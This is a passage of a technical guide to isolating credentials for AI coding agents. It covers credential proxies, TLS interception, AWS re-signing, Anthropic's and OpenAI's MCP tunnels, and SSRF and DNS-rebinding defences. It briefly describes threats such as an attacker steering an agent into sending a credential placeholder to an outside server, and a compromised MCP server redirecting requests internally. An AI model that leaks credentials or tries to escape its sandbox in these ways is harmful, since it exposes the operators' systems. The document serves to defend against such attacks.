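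In step 4, a proxy can either overwrite the header or search for the placeholder and replace it. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes both. For services that Docker already supports, the proxy overwrites the header regardless of its contents. For custom secrets, an experimental feature, it inserts the secret only where it finds the placeholder. Replacement makes it easier to use several accounts at one service, but it doesn't restrict which programs can use the secret, because they can all read the placeholder.

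A placeholder also needs a list of hosts that may receive the real value. Anthropic lets customers mark a stored credential as "unrestricted", so that the proxy substitutes the secret in requests to any host the sandbox's network policy permits. If that policy permits the whole internet, an attacker could get the agent to send the placeholder to the attacker's server, which would receive the real key.

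### Decrypting the request

To add a token to an HTTPS request, the proxy has to intercept TLS by accepting the client's encrypted connection itself and opening a second one to the service. The client accepts this connection only if the proxy presents a certificate for tickets.corp.example from a certificate authority (CA) that the client trusts. The operator therefore creates a private CA, gives its signing key to the proxy and adds the CA's certificate to the sandbox's trust store, the list of authorities that programs there accept. When a client connects, the proxy generates a certificate for the requested name and signs it with that key. microsandbox, a tool that runs untrusted code in small virtual machines, creates these certificates on demand. The proxy also has to check the real service's certificate, since the client no longer receives it.

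Adding the CA to one trust store often isn't enough, because some programs keep their own list of trusted CAs, as Reflection found with its Beam sandboxes. LangChain handles many of these cases by setting the usual environment variables so that programs use the system's list.

Freestyle warns that the machine intercepting the traffic can read every credential, cookie and message body that passes through, so it makes sense to decrypt as little as possible. LangChain's proxy decrypts only traffic to hosts with a credential rule and passes other HTTPS connections through unchanged.

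By default, microsandbox uses one CA for all the sandboxes on a machine and keeps it after those sandboxes are gone. A separate CA for each sandbox, valid only for the hosts that need it, would do less damage if someone stole its key.

### Four ways to connect the client

The simplest way to get a request to the proxy is to change the address that the client calls. Many programs have a setting for the base URL, the address at the start of every request. Anthropic's guide to secure deployment describes how customers can use this setting in Claude Code, its coding agent, to send model requests to a proxy they choose. The client addresses the proxy directly, so the proxy can read the request without impersonating another site.

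In *We lied to our Claude Code agent*, Listen Labs describes giving its agent a dummy key and a base URL that leads to the company's own proxy, which replaces the dummy with the real key. The sandbox's network rules block every other destination. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a paper on a healthcare company's agents, places the proxy in a second container beside each agent, and the agent calls it at a local address. The paper reports that the company's earlier audit had found keys in shell start-up files, world-readable configuration files and project folders. The drawback of using a base URL is that it covers one service at a time and works only if the client has a setting for it.

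The second design uses proxy environment variables, usually HTTP_PROXY and HTTPS_PROXY. One pair covers many services, but the proxy has to intercept TLS, and each program has to follow the variables. Anthropic's guide lists curl, pip, npm and git among the programs that do. The fetch function in Node.js ignores the variables by default, although version 24 added a setting that makes it follow them.

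Code that bypasses the variables doesn't get the token. In ZenML's demonstration, the sandbox can connect directly to the wiki, which returns a 401 error because the request has no token. The code could still send files to an attacker's server, so the operator has to block direct connections, as Listen Labs does.

The third design, transparent interception, sends traffic through the proxy whether or not the client is configured to use it. In Freestyle's guide, all of a sandbox's traffic goes through another machine, which redirects TCP ports 80 and 443 to the proxy. That machine also rejects UDP on port 443, because HTTP/3 runs over UDP and would bypass the redirect. Newer clients that would otherwise use HTTP/3 then fall back to ordinary HTTPS. Loganathan prefers this design because not every language or package manager follows HTTP_PROXY. The client still has to accept the proxy's certificate.

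Docker combines the second and third designs. According to its architecture description, agents send web traffic through a forward proxy, which the client has to address, while other TCP connections are proxied transparently. Both routes enforce the network rules, but Docker mentions credential injection only for the forward proxy. A program that ignores the proxy settings would therefore still be subject to the network rules but might not get its credential.

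The fourth design makes the authenticated request outside the sandbox. Anthropic's hosted agents call external tools over MCP through a dedicated proxy. Anthropic stores the customer's tokens in a vault, a separate store for secrets. The proxy receives a token that identifies the session, fetches the matching credential from the vault and calls the external service. Neither the sandbox nor the harness has the credential. The ticket service could offer the agent a tool that fetches one ticket by number, which would give it much narrower access than letting it browse the whole site.

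But somebody has to build the tool, and it has to be able to reach the private service, perhaps through a tunnel. Ordinary command-line programs in the sandbox also can't use the tool, which may be why Anthropic later extended its vaults to environment variables. According to the announcement, a customer can register an API key with a variable name and a list of domains, and the sandbox holds only a placeholder.

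| Design | What the client needs | TLS interception | What happens if code avoids it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed base URL | A setting for the service's address | No | The request has no real key, but data can leave unless the network blocks it |
| Proxy variables | To follow the variables and accept the proxy's CA | Yes, for HTTPS | The same |
| Transparent interception | To accept the proxy's CA | Yes, for HTTPS | Code can't skip it on redirected ports, but other ports and protocols need their own rules |
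| Vault and tool proxy | To call the tool | No | The sandbox has no credential to use, but its other traffic needs separate rules |

For the ticket service, changing the server address is probably the easiest place to start, because ticket clients usually let the user set it. Transparent interception is worthwhile when the agent writes its own scripts and uses many services. A tool is best when the agent needs only a few well-defined operations.

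### Tracekit Box

Ghosh (2026) acknowledges in *Tracekit Box* that credential proxies are an old idea. Ghosh's open-source system is useful mainly because its rules for placeholders are unusually strict and the paper reports tests of them. Each job runs in a small virtual machine with no network card, so all its traffic must go through a channel to a proxy on the host.

The operator binds each secret to exact hostnames, with no wildcards, and to one header. The sandboxed machine gets a placeholder made of the secret's name and 32 hexadecimal digits. The proxy substitutes the real value only in that header of requests to those hosts. If it finds the placeholder anywhere else in traffic it can read, it blocks the request and records the attempt. The placeholder would be useless to an outsider, so the block serves mainly as a warning that something is trying to move the secret.

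A service may also send the secret back, for example in an error message that repeats the request's headers. The Box proxy searches responses for the secret in plain text and four encoded forms, including hexadecimal and base64. It replaces each match with text of the same length so the response's stated length stays correct. To keep responses searchable, it requests them uncompressed and refuses partial responses and WebSocket connections. Docker masks custom secrets in a similar way, but warns that a service could defeat the filter by splitting a secret across several fields. Box's filter seems to have the same weakness because it also searches for known forms of the value.

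By default, the proxy decrypts only connections to hosts that have a secret. It creates a separate CA for each box, restricted to those hosts. The placeholder could leave the machine unnoticed over other HTTPS connections, but the real value is never inside the sandbox to be sent. Box also won't start if a file in the agent's workspace contains the secret.

On 26 October 2026, Box passed all 13 of its end-to-end checks. In one, which took 0.10 seconds, a test server received the real value in the right header while the virtual machine held only the placeholder. In another, which took 0.09 seconds, the proxy blocked the same placeholder in a different header. These times cover whole checks, so they don't measure the delay that the proxy adds, and Ghosh ran no performance benchmark. The checks also follow fixed scripts, and Ghosh has not yet tested Box with a capable agent told to escape.

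Fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of odd inputs, revealed more. It found nine bugs, six of them in the proxy, and Ghosh reports fixing all nine. In the most serious, a request inside a connection to a permitted host could name a different site in an unusual format. The proxy's check missed the second name, so the proxy added the real secret. A server that routed requests by that name could then have passed the secret to the wrong site. Another bug let a response with an invalid status code skip redaction. A rule that limits a secret to one host and one header therefore works only if the proxy and the service interpret each request the same way.

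Ghosh's comparison with other products needs some caution. He marks agent sandboxes as a group, including OpenShell, as not keeping keys out of the sandbox. But Red Hat says OpenShell does keep model API keys out, by having the agent call a local address and the proxy add the key.

A small test of a commercial product agrees with Ghosh's checks. In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested a vault sold by their own company, Corvic. Code in the sandbox called GitHub without a token and got an authenticated reply, but it found no credential in its environment variables or the usual files. Three outside services that repeat a request's headers showed no token, so the proxy hadn't added it to requests for the wrong hosts. All 16 probes gave the expected security result, but the team didn't test redirects or DNS rebinding.

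The one functional failure involved an economic data service that expects its key in the query string, the part of a web address after the question mark. The vault put the key in the Authorization header instead, so the service rejected the request, though nothing leaked. A credential proxy has to use each service's authentication method, and some methods are much harder to handle than a header.

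### Signed cloud requests

AWS doesn't receive the secret key at all. The client uses it to sign each request, and AWS repeats the calculation with its own copy. The current method, Signature Version 4, uses HMAC, a function that combines a key and a message into a short code. Without the key, nobody can feasibly produce the right code. The client first derives a signing key:

k₁ = HMAC("AWS4" + secret key, date)
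k₂ = HMAC(k₁, region)
k₃ = HMAC(k₂, service)
k₄ = HMAC(k₃, "aws4_request")

It then computes HMAC(k₄, m), where m contains the time, the date, region and service, and a hash of the request. The hash covers the method, path, query, selected headers and usually the body. If the sandbox signs with a placeholder key, the signature is wrong, and the proxy can't repair it by replacing one string with another.

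LangChain's proxy instead signs the request again. The sandbox gets placeholder AWS keys so that Amazon's software will start, and the proxy replaces the resulting signature with a real one. It does this only for the AWS hostnames it recognises, and it rejects unencrypted requests to them. The operator can supply a fixed key or, on some deployments, let LangSmith use a role that provides temporary keys. The role's permissions still apply in full, so code in a sandbox that mounts a storage bucket as read-only can still write to the bucket through Amazon's interface unless the role forbids it.

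Google Cloud is easier in one respect, because its requests carry an access token that a proxy can replace. LangChain's proxy creates the token from a service account (an identity for software) whose key stays outside the sandbox. Google's command-line tool accepts a placeholder, but client libraries that search for credentials in Google's standard way find none and fail.

### Git, databases and pinned certificates

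Git can use either HTTPS or SSH, an encrypted protocol for remote access. Over HTTPS, a proxy can add an access token as it would for any web request. LangChain's example creates a short-lived GitHub token outside the sandbox and gives it to the proxy. The operator has to renew the token when reusing the sandbox. This is easy to get wrong because an update replaces the whole proxy configuration, so one that includes the new token but omits the network rules deletes those rules.

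Anthropic handles Git separately from its vault for tools. It uses the repository's token to copy the repository when the sandbox starts, then "wires" the token into the local Git remote, the setting for where Git pushes and pulls. Anthropic says the agent never handles the token but doesn't say where the token is kept afterwards. If Anthropic put it in the remote's address, Git would save it in a configuration file that any program in the sandbox could read. That would conflict with Anthropic's aim of keeping tokens unreachable, so a component outside the sandbox may supply the token instead.

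An SSH client proves its identity with a signature from a private key. Docker can forward signature requests to an SSH agent, a small program on the developer's computer that holds the key. Code in the sandbox can request signatures but can't copy the key, much as with LangChain's AWS proxy. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) proposes a tighter arrangement in which a trusted program outside the AI agent carries out limited SSH actions itself. The paper describes a prototype and a plan for evaluating it.

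Databases are even harder to support this way. PostgreSQL, for example, has its own protocol and commonly uses a password exchange in which the client never sends the password itself, so a proxy would have to understand that protocol and log in on the client's behalf. LangChain's proxy passes PostgreSQL and Redis connections through unchanged, so the client must supply the password. Box supports secrets only for web traffic. An operator who wants to keep a database password out of the sandbox can give the agent a tool that runs the queries elsewhere.

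Interception also fails when a program uses certificate pinning, which makes it accept only one particular certificate or issuer. microsandbox lets operators exempt the affected hosts from interception, but its proxy can't add a header to traffic it doesn't decrypt. If the program has a base URL setting, using it may solve the problem. Otherwise, the operator again has to use a separate tool or put the credential in the sandbox.

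### Short-lived tokens for each user

A single permanent token would give every developer's agent the same access to the ticket service. It would be better to give each agent a short-lived token with the rights of the developer who started it, but then the proxy can't rely on a token the operator stored in advance.

LangChain's proxy gets credentials through a callback. When it has no current token for a host, it sends a request to a service that the customer runs. The request identifies the destination, the sandbox and, in most cases, the user who created the sandbox. The service replies with the headers to add and how long the proxy may keep them. If the service doesn't reply properly, the proxy rejects the agent's request. A sandbox created with a shared service key has no user attached, so the customer has to decide what access it should get.

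The request for a token is itself sensitive. OAuth, a common system for giving programs limited access to an account, uses a refresh token to obtain new short-lived tokens. Docker runs this exchange on the host and gives the sandbox only a substitute value, though an optional passthrough setting sends the real tokens into the sandbox. Private image registries may direct clients to another server to log in. By default, Docker's proxy sends the password only to the registry's own host or to known login servers. The operator has to approve the exact host and path of any other server.

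Even short-lived tokens are usually bearer tokens, which anyone with a copy can use. Ganesan objects to vaults and proxies because, although they keep the agent from reading the token, a copy stolen from elsewhere still works. His proposed Agent Authenticator would give each agent a separate key for each service, stored in hardware it can't be extracted from. The hardware would sign every authentication for a named service and action, and the resulting access token would work only with that key. Ganesan has not built the full system, and a service that supports none of its methods would still need an ordinary token.

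### The proxy needs a route too

The proxy makes the final connection to the ticket service, so it must run somewhere that can reach 10.0.12.7. Adding a token doesn't provide that network access. Cloudflare's example, where code outside the sandbox adds a token for an internal code host, also works only if the request can reach that host.

Many proxies refuse private addresses on purpose. Ghosh says that Box refuses them even if they are on the operator's allowlist, so it couldn't fetch the ticket. LangChain's hosted proxy also blocks them. Customers who run LangSmith themselves can open a private destination by adding it to the allowlist. On these self-hosted installations, a wildcard rule that permits every host on ports 80 and 443 also opens internal sites on those ports, even though it looks like ordinary web access.

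The company can therefore run the proxy inside its own network, where the proxy can reach the ticket service and the real token never has to leave the company. But if the sandbox is on the vendor's network, its requests still need a way to reach the proxy.

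## Relays that carry calls to named internal services

A relay, or tunnel, carries requests from the vendor's machines into the company's network. The company runs the program at its own end of the relay and lists in advance which internal services that program may call.

Anthropic and OpenAI both offer tunnels for MCP servers, so the ticket service needs an MCP server in front of it. This small program offers the agent a tool such as "get ticket" and turns each call into an ordinary request to the service. Anthropic lists ticketing systems among the typical candidates for this setup.

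### A path to one service

Kurylenko argues that a hosted agent should reach a few approved tools but never the network they run on. Kurylenko objects to all the usual ways companies make a private service available, which are a public endpoint, a third party's tunnel, and a VPN or peering link. A public endpoint weakens the boundary that kept the service private, and a third party's tunnel adds another vendor for the company to review, contract with and trust.

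With a tunnel, the vendor never uses the private address. Its side of the tunnel uses a name or an identifier, and only the program inside the company's network connects to 10.0.12.7. Overlapping address ranges therefore don't matter, and nobody has to exchange routes. This is a better argument for a tunnel than the complaint that VPNs and peering give broad network access, because a company can restrict those links.

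### Connections go out and requests come in

Both vendors describe their tunnels as outbound-only, meaning that a machine inside the company's network opens the connection. Company firewalls usually refuse connections from outside but let internal machines open connections to the internet. Once a connection is open, data can flow over it in both directions, so the company doesn't have to open a port to the outside.

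Anthropic's *Architecture and components* states that "outbound-only" describes the tunnel's connection, not the requests sent over it. The tunnel needs no inbound ports, but tool calls still travel inward through it, and each one starts something inside the network. The firewall can't read these calls because they are encrypted, so the program at the inner end of the tunnel, rather than the firewall, decides which ones to let through.

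### Anthropic's MCP tunnels

According to Anthropic's *MCP tunnels*, the company runs two programs side by side. One is cloudflared, an open-source connector from the network company Cloudflare, which keeps a connection open to Cloudflare's servers. The other is Anthropic's routing program, called the proxy, which decrypts each request and determines where to send it.

Anthropic assigns the tunnel a domain, such as abc123.tunnel.anthropic.com, and the company chooses a subdomain for each MCP server. If the ticket MCP server listens on port 9000 of the ticket machine, the proxy's configuration needs this route:

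```yaml
routes:
  tickets: http://10.0.12.7:9000
```

Claude can then call the server at https://tickets.abc123.tunnel.anthropic.com, followed by whatever path the server uses (often /mcp). A call goes through these steps:

1. When the tunnel starts, cloudflared connects to Cloudflare on port 7844 and identifies itself with a secret tunnel token.
2. The agent calls the ticket tool. Anthropic's back end connects to Cloudflare using mutual TLS, in which both sides present certificates. Together with a check on IP addresses, this keeps other clients out of the tunnel.
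3. Cloudflare passes the data over the open connection to cloudflared, which hands it to the proxy.
4. Inside that stream, Anthropic's back end and the proxy set up a second layer of TLS, and the proxy decrypts the request.
5. The proxy finds the route for "tickets", checks the destination address and forwards the request to 10.0.12.7:9000.
6. The response returns along the same path.

The outer layer of TLS ends at Cloudflare, so the inner layer keeps Cloudflare from reading the tickets. The proxy presents a certificate signed by a certificate authority that the company has registered with Anthropic, and only the company holds the private keys. Anthropic won't connect to a tunnel until the company has registered an authority, so an operator can't skip this layer by accident. Cloudflare can still see when the tunnel is busy and how much data it carries.

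This arrangement requires less setup in the sandbox than the TLS interception that many credential proxies need. Anthropic's back end is the client, so it has to accept the company's certificate, and nobody has to install anything in the sandbox's trust stores. The last step may be unencrypted, as with the http:// address above. If the route uses https://, the operator also has to configure which certificate authorities the proxy trusts for the internal server.

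According to Anthropic's *MCP tunnels reference*, the proxy chooses a route by hostname alone, and a route's destination consists of a scheme, a host and a port. The proxy rejects any route that includes a path, and it forwards each request's path unchanged. A route therefore can't allow access to the ticket tool while blocking an admin page on the same port, so the company should give the MCP server a port that serves nothing else.

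Adding a second server takes one more route and a new connector, the entry through which Claude's users find the server. It doesn't need a new certificate, because the existing one covers every subdomain of the tunnel, according to Anthropic's set-up guide. This means one line in a configuration file can make another internal service available to an outside agent, so changes to that file deserve the same review as changes to a firewall.

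### The reversed address check

By default, Anthropic's proxy connects only to IPv4 addresses in the three RFC 1918 private ranges, which a sandbox filter blocks. Anthropic's *Troubleshoot MCP tunnels* says the proxy's restriction is there to protect against SSRF. Protection against SSRF is also a reason to block private addresses in a sandbox.

The rules differ because sandboxed code can try any address and has to be kept away from internal machines, while the tunnel's proxy is meant to reach internal machines that the company has already listed. A listed hostname could still resolve to an unexpected address. For example, a mistake or an attack could make the company's DNS return 169.254.169.254. Without the check, the proxy would then relay requests to the metadata service of its own cloud machine, as Capital One's firewall did. The check prevents this by making the proxy refuse link-local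 addresses, which are outside the RFC 1918 blocks.

The two kinds of rule treat these destinations differently:

| Destination | Docker's default block list, early 2026 | Anthropic's tunnel proxy, default |
|---|---|---|
| 10.0.12.7, the ticket machine | Refuses | Permits |
| Any other machine in 10.0.0.0/8 | Refuses | Permits |
| 169.254.169.254, the metadata service | Refuses | Refuses |
| 127.0.0.1, the machine making the connection | Refuses | Refuses |
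| 100.64.0.0/10, carrier-grade NAT | Permits | Refuses |
| 168.63.129.16, Azure's platform service | Permits | Refuses |
| Ordinary public addresses | Permits | Refuses |

The proxy refuses the carrier-grade and Azure addresses that Docker's list missed because it uses an allowlist.

The default is still very broad. The three private blocks contain 17,891,328 addresses, and if the route's hostname starts to point at another internal machine, the check will pass. A route that gives the address itself, like the one above, avoids this because there is no name to look up. For other routes, the operator can set a narrower list:

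```yaml
upstream:
  allowed_ips:
    - 10.0.12.7
```

This setting replaces the three default blocks, so the proxy can connect to the ticket machine and nothing else. Anthropic's *MCP tunnels security* recommends listing the smallest ranges that cover the company's MCP servers and calls the list the proxy's primary SSRF defence.

The setting replaces the default list rather than adding to it, which can surprise operators. Some managed Kubernetes services give internal services addresses outside the RFC 1918 blocks, such as Anthropic's example of 100.64.12.0/22. An operator who lists only that range cuts off every server in the private blocks, including the ticket server. Anthropic's example therefore lists all three private blocks as well as the new range, which keeps all of these servers reachable but permits more addresses than the default. Listing only the ticket server's address, 10.0.12.7,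 and the new range would permit 1,025 addresses instead of nearly 18 million.

Replacing the default ranges is still the better design, because a setting that could only add ranges would never let an operator narrow the default. Forgetting a range is also a safe mistake, since it results in a refused connection and a log message. Permitting 0.0.0.0/0 is unsafe because it covers every IPv4 address, and Anthropic warns against it outside isolated testing.

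### OpenAI's Secure MCP Tunnel

OpenAI's *Secure MCP Tunnel* needs only one program inside the company's network, an open-source client called tunnel-client. The client collects work from a queue at OpenAI by long polling. It sends a request, which the server holds open until work arrives or a time limit passes, and then it sends another. In ordinary polling, the server replies at once, usually to report that there is no work.

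A call to the ticket tool works like this:

1. The agent calls the tool, and the OpenAI product it runs in sends an MCP message to an endpoint that OpenAI hosts.
2. OpenAI's tunnel service puts the message in the queue for that tunnel.
3. tunnel-client receives the message as the reply to its open HTTPS request.
4. It forwards the message to the MCP server at the address in its own configuration. It can also pass the message to a server process that it has started on the same machine.
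5. It posts the server's response to OpenAI in another HTTPS request.
6. The tunnel service returns the response to the product.

At the network level, the tool call is a response to a request from inside the network, but OpenAI's side still determines what the call contains. Kurylenko writes that OpenAI chose this method because firewalls and company proxies already handle outbound HTTPS, and because the client requests only as much work as it can process.

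In OpenAI's Responses API, a developer puts a tunnel ID in the tool's definition instead of the server's URL, so the caller never gives an address. One tunnel can have several channels, each leading to a different MCP server in the tunnel client's configuration (OpenAI, *Secure MCP Tunnel client*, 2026).

The final response must arrive within 120 seconds of the request entering the queue, and progress messages don't extend this deadline. By default, one calling application can send 600 requests a minute through a tunnel, and the complete message can't exceed 10 MiB in either direction. Reading a hundred tickets overnight is well within these limits. A three-minute search would exceed the deadline, so the MCP server would have to start it in one call and fetch the result in another.

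The client must also handle redirects, which are replies that send it to another address. A faulty or compromised MCP server could redirect the client to a different internal service, turning the client into an SSRF tool and sending the developer's token along with the request. OpenAI's release notes for version 0.0.14 describe a fix that makes the client reject redirects to a different origin (a combination of scheme, host and port) when it forwards MCP requests, and send the caller's headers only to the configured origin.

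Kurylenko counts easy set-up as an advantage, since a developer can connect an MCP server on a laptop without waiting for a VPN, a firewall rule or a peering change. Security teams may disagree, because whoever approves those changes can ask whether an outside agent should have access to the service at all. OpenAI's permissions partly replace this check, since a person needs one role to create a tunnel and another to run the client, and an organisation's administrators grant both.

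The firewall is less help because, by default, the client connects to api.openai.com on port 443, like any other program that uses OpenAI's API. A company therefore can't block the tunnel by hostname without blocking the API too. Anthropic's connector uses port 7844 and a published set of addresses, which a firewall can block separately.

### Harpoon

Many internal services have an ordinary web interface (a REST API) and no MCP server. OpenAI's client includes a component called Harpoon for these. The operator registers each service as a target with a label:

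```
--harpoon.target="label=tickets,url=https://tickets.corp.example,desc=Support tickets"
```

The agent can then call "tickets" but can't supply its own URL. Harpoon makes the request from inside the company's network and is available only if the operator has at least one valid target. OpenAI's notes for an earlier release list restrictions on a request's method, headers, duration, and size, and on the number of redirects.

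Restricting methods helps because address rules can't distinguish reading a ticket from deleting one. If the operator permits only GET, the method that normally reads data, the agent shouldn't be able to delete tickets through an interface that requires DELETE. This works only if the ticket service uses methods properly. Some older services change data in response to GET, and others use POST for both searches and edits.

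A size limit caps how much one call can return, although an agent can make many calls. Redirects also need limits, because a label restricts an agent only if the request ends up at the service the operator registered. The released notes also mention filters for private hosts that the client may register automatically, and Harpoon helps with sign-in as well as with the company's own targets. The list of active targets may therefore include some that nobody entered by hand, so an operator should check it in the client's admin page.

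### How the tunnels differ

| | Anthropic's MCP tunnels | OpenAI's Secure MCP Tunnel |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the transport | Cloudflare operates the network, and Anthropic controls the tunnel | OpenAI |
| Where payloads are readable | Anthropic's back end, the company's proxy and the MCP server | OpenAI's tunnel service, the company's client and the MCP server |
| How a call selects its destination | By hostname, which the proxy matches to a route before it checks the address | By tunnel ID and channel, or by label for Harpoon |
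| Who can use a tunnel | The organisation that created it | The organisations and workspaces linked to it, subject to user permissions |

OpenAI doesn't describe a second layer of encryption like Anthropic's inner TLS. Its tunnel has less need of one because HTTPS already protects the traffic between the company and OpenAI, with no other tunnel provider in between. However, OpenAI supports networks where the company's own proxy decrypts outgoing HTTPS, and such a proxy could read the tickets. OpenAI can read them too, as the AI vendor can with self-hosted sandboxes.

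Anthropic and OpenAI also control access to tunnels differently. An Anthropic tunnel works only with the product it was created in, either the developer console or the chat application, claude.ai. Anthropic says it refuses calls from the wrong organisation before any traffic reaches the customer's network. OpenAI lets an administrator link one tunnel to several organisations and workspaces. Each link gives another group a route to the same MCP server, so it makes sense to review the links as well as the client's configuration.

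Anthropic's product is the less settled of the two. Anthropic released it as a research preview on 19 May 2026, and it was still one in late November. Companies have to request access, and claude.ai customers also need an Enterprise plan. Anthropic makes no commitment on uptime or support and may discontinue the tunnels at any time. Anthropic's *Tunnels* warns that the programming interface can change without a deprecation period, and a new version has already replaced the first.

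OpenAI's guide had no preview or beta label in November 2026, but it didn't announce general availability either. The client's version numbers were still 0.0.x. OpenAI describes its traffic limits as protections for the service and doesn't guarantee speed. A company could reasonably try either tunnel for reading tickets, but it should keep another way to read them in case the tunnel stops working.

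### Why the tunnel doesn't log in

The tunnel's credentials identify organisations and machines, but not the developer who started the agent. Mutual TLS proves to Cloudflare that a call comes from Anthropic, and the inner certificate proves to Anthropic that the call has reached the company's proxy. Every developer's call reaches the ticket MCP server from the same proxy on the same network.

If the MCP server accepted these calls without a login, everyone who could use the connector would have the same access to tickets. This would repeat the mistake of treating network position as a credential. Anthropic therefore tells customers to require OAuth on every MCP server, so that each person signs in and their calls carry their own token. The MCP server also needs its own login for the ticket service, and it has to apply the developer's permissions when it uses that login.

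Sign-in gets harder when the company's login server is also private. Anthropic's *Authenticate to MCP servers behind a tunnel* explains that requests come from both the developer's browser and Anthropic's servers. The browser loads the sign-in page, where the developer approves access. Anthropic's servers read the login server's metadata (a published list of its addresses), register as a client if necessary, and exchange a one-time code from the browser for a token.

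A private login server usually lists internal hostnames in its metadata. The browser can load them if the developer is on the company network, but Anthropic's servers can't. Moving everything to a tunnel hostname doesn't work either, because tunnel hostnames accept connections only from Claude and the browser couldn't load the sign-in page. The company has to split the addresses. It first adds a route for the login server:

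```yaml
routes:
  tickets: http://10.0.12.7:9000
  auth: https://sso.corp.example:8443
```

The administrator then enters the sign-in page's internal address in the connector's settings, along with a token address under auth.abc123.tunnel.anthropic.com. The user signs in through a browser over the company network, and Anthropic's servers exchange the code through the tunnel. If the operator has narrowed allowed_ips to the ticket machine, the list must also include the login server's address.

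Anthropic accepts a token address only if it is a tunnel address or has the same origin as the sign-in page. This restriction is sensible because Anthropic's servers send the authorization code and the client's credentials to that address. A company that controls its login server can publish the separate sign-in and token addresses in the server's metadata instead of using the special connector settings.

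The extra route adds risk because it forwards every path on the login server's port, and a login server is a more serious target than a ticket queue. Companies should put the token and registration functions on a separate port if they can.

In OpenAI's design, the hosted product looks up the MCP server's login server through the tunnel. Harpoon can then fetch the login server's metadata, register a client and refresh tokens from inside the network. But OpenAI doesn't tunnel the login server automatically, and warns that sign-in may fail if that server is reachable from neither the public internet nor the client's machine. As with Anthropic's tunnel, the browser needs a separate route to the sign-in page.

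### Which machine sends the tool call

An agent's tool call can start outside its sandbox. *MCP connections* describes the connection_origin setting in OpenAI's Agents API. With the default value, "service", OpenAI's servers connect to the MCP server. With "environment", the connection comes from the session's sandbox. A third option starts the MCP server as a process inside the sandbox and exchanges messages with it directly.

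Where a call originates determines which network rules apply to it. A rule in the sandbox that blocks 10.0.0.0/8 has no effect on a call from the vendor's servers, and an agent whose sandbox has no network access can still read tickets through a tunnel. Keeping the connection outside the sandbox is good for security, because a malicious package in the sandbox can't connect to the ticket service directly. But the sandbox's firewall rules and logs don't show everything the agent can reach.

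Where a call originates also determines where its credential can be kept. OpenAI's vault works only for calls from OpenAI's servers. Calls from the sandbox over HTTP need a token in the session's configuration or a trusted proxy that adds one. A server process inside the sandbox gets its credentials through environment variables, which any code there can read. In sandboxes that OpenAI hosts, this last option is supported only with unrestricted network access, so an operator who chose it to keep the tool local would have to give up the sandbox's network rules.

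Calls can come from both origins in one set-up. InfoQ's *Anthropic Introduces MCP Tunnels for Private Agent Access to Internal Systems* notes that Anthropic still manages an agent's orchestration when the customer hosts the sandbox. A shell command then runs beside the ticket service and can try to connect to it directly, while a call to the ticket tool starts at Anthropic and comes in through the tunnel. The customer has to restrict both paths, because a narrow route in the tunnel's proxy doesn't stop the shell command.

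For the developer who wants one bug fixed, the simplest choice is to let the vendor's service make the call and keep private addresses blocked in the sandbox. This works less well for a script that processes thousands of tickets, because the script can't use the tunnel's hostname and each ticket would have to pass through the model. That job needs a direct connection from a sandbox inside the company, with the address rules and credential proxy it requires.

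## Whether address and domain rules do what they say

Firewalls, credential proxies and tunnels all check the requested destination against a rule. If the traffic then goes somewhere else, the rule gives no protection, and a credential proxy may send a real token to the wrong machine.

Address rules are easiest to enforce in a packet filter, because each packet carries the address that the network will use. A filter that drops everything sent to 10.0.0.0/8 works regardless of which name the sender looked up. Proxies, tunnels and web-fetching tools usually start with a name or a URL and have to convert it to an address, and most of the weaknesses below arise in that step.

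### A sound check

A program that makes requests for untrusted code can check each destination in five steps:

1. Parse the URL once to get the host and port. Refuse the request if the policy doesn't permit them.
2. Look up the host and collect every IPv4 and IPv6 address in the reply. If the host is already an address, convert it to its bits.
3. Extract any IPv4 address contained in an IPv6 address, then compare every address with the forbidden ranges. Refuse the request if any of them matches.
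4. Connect to one of the tested addresses without looking up the name again. Use the original name for TLS and for the Host header, the line of the request that names the site.
5. If the reply is a redirect, return to step 1 with the new URL.

Suppose a sandbox may use the public internet but no private addresses, and code in it requests https://files.example.net/ through a proxy. The owner of a domain can publish any address for it, and this owner has published 10.0.12.7, the address of the ticket service. In step 1, the proxy finds the host files.example.net and port 443, which look like those of any public website. The lookup in step 2 returns 10.0.12.7. In step 3, the proxy compares the first eight bits of that address, 00001010, with the fixed bits of 10.0.0.0/8. They match, so it refuses the request without contacting the ticket service.

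The proxy should also refuse if the reply contains both 10.0.12.7 and a public address, because a program that checks only one address and lets its networking library choose may connect to the other.

An agent that needs the ticket service needs an exception in step 3. The exception should cover both the name and the address, so that tickets.corp.example may resolve to 10.0.12.7 and no other private address. If someone changes the DNS record to 10.0.12.8, the request fails. An exception for the address alone would also let a request to files.example.net reach the ticket service if that name resolved to 10.0.12.7.

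An ordinary proxy handles step 5 automatically, because it passes the redirect back to the client, which has to make a new request. A tool that follows redirects itself must either repeat the check or reject redirects to a different origin, as OpenAI's tunnel client does.

Ghosh's Tracekit Box resolves each name once, on the host, and connects to the address it has checked. It also refuses connections to the host's own addresses, including public ones, since services on the host may be listening there. Some cloud machines have a public address that doesn't appear on any of their network interfaces. Box can't discover that address, so the operator has to add it.

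### DNS rebinding

Step 4 prevents DNS rebinding. Suppose a proxy looks up files.example.net, receives a public address and approves it. It then gives the URL to an ordinary HTTP library, which looks up the name again. The domain's owner controls the answers to both lookups and can make the first one expire immediately. If the second answer is 10.0.12.7, the library connects to the ticket service even though the proxy never tested that address. Step 4 avoids the second lookup by connecting to the address the proxy tested.

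TLS offers some protection, because the machine at 10.0.12.7 has no certificate for files.example.net and a client that checks certificates would reject the connection. However, the client may be the untrusted code, which can ignore certificate errors. Many internal dashboards also use plain HTTP, which doesn't use certificates.

Firewalls that build address rules from DNS replies, as some Kubernetes tools do, should also check each address against the forbidden ranges before permitting it. Otherwise, if the owner of a permitted name publishes 10.0.12.7, the firewall opens a route to the ticket service.

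### Other ways to write an address

An IPv4 address is 32 bits, usually written in dotted form, such as 10.0.12.7. Some programs also accept it as a single decimal number, in this case 10 × 2²⁴ + 12 × 2⁸ + 7 = 167,775,239. A filter that searches the URL for text beginning "10." misses the decimal form, but one that converts the host to bits before checking it refuses both.

Two programs can also read the same address differently. Some treat a number with a leading zero as octal (base 8), and others ignore the zero. The filter should therefore connect to the address it parsed, so that no other program has to interpret the original text.

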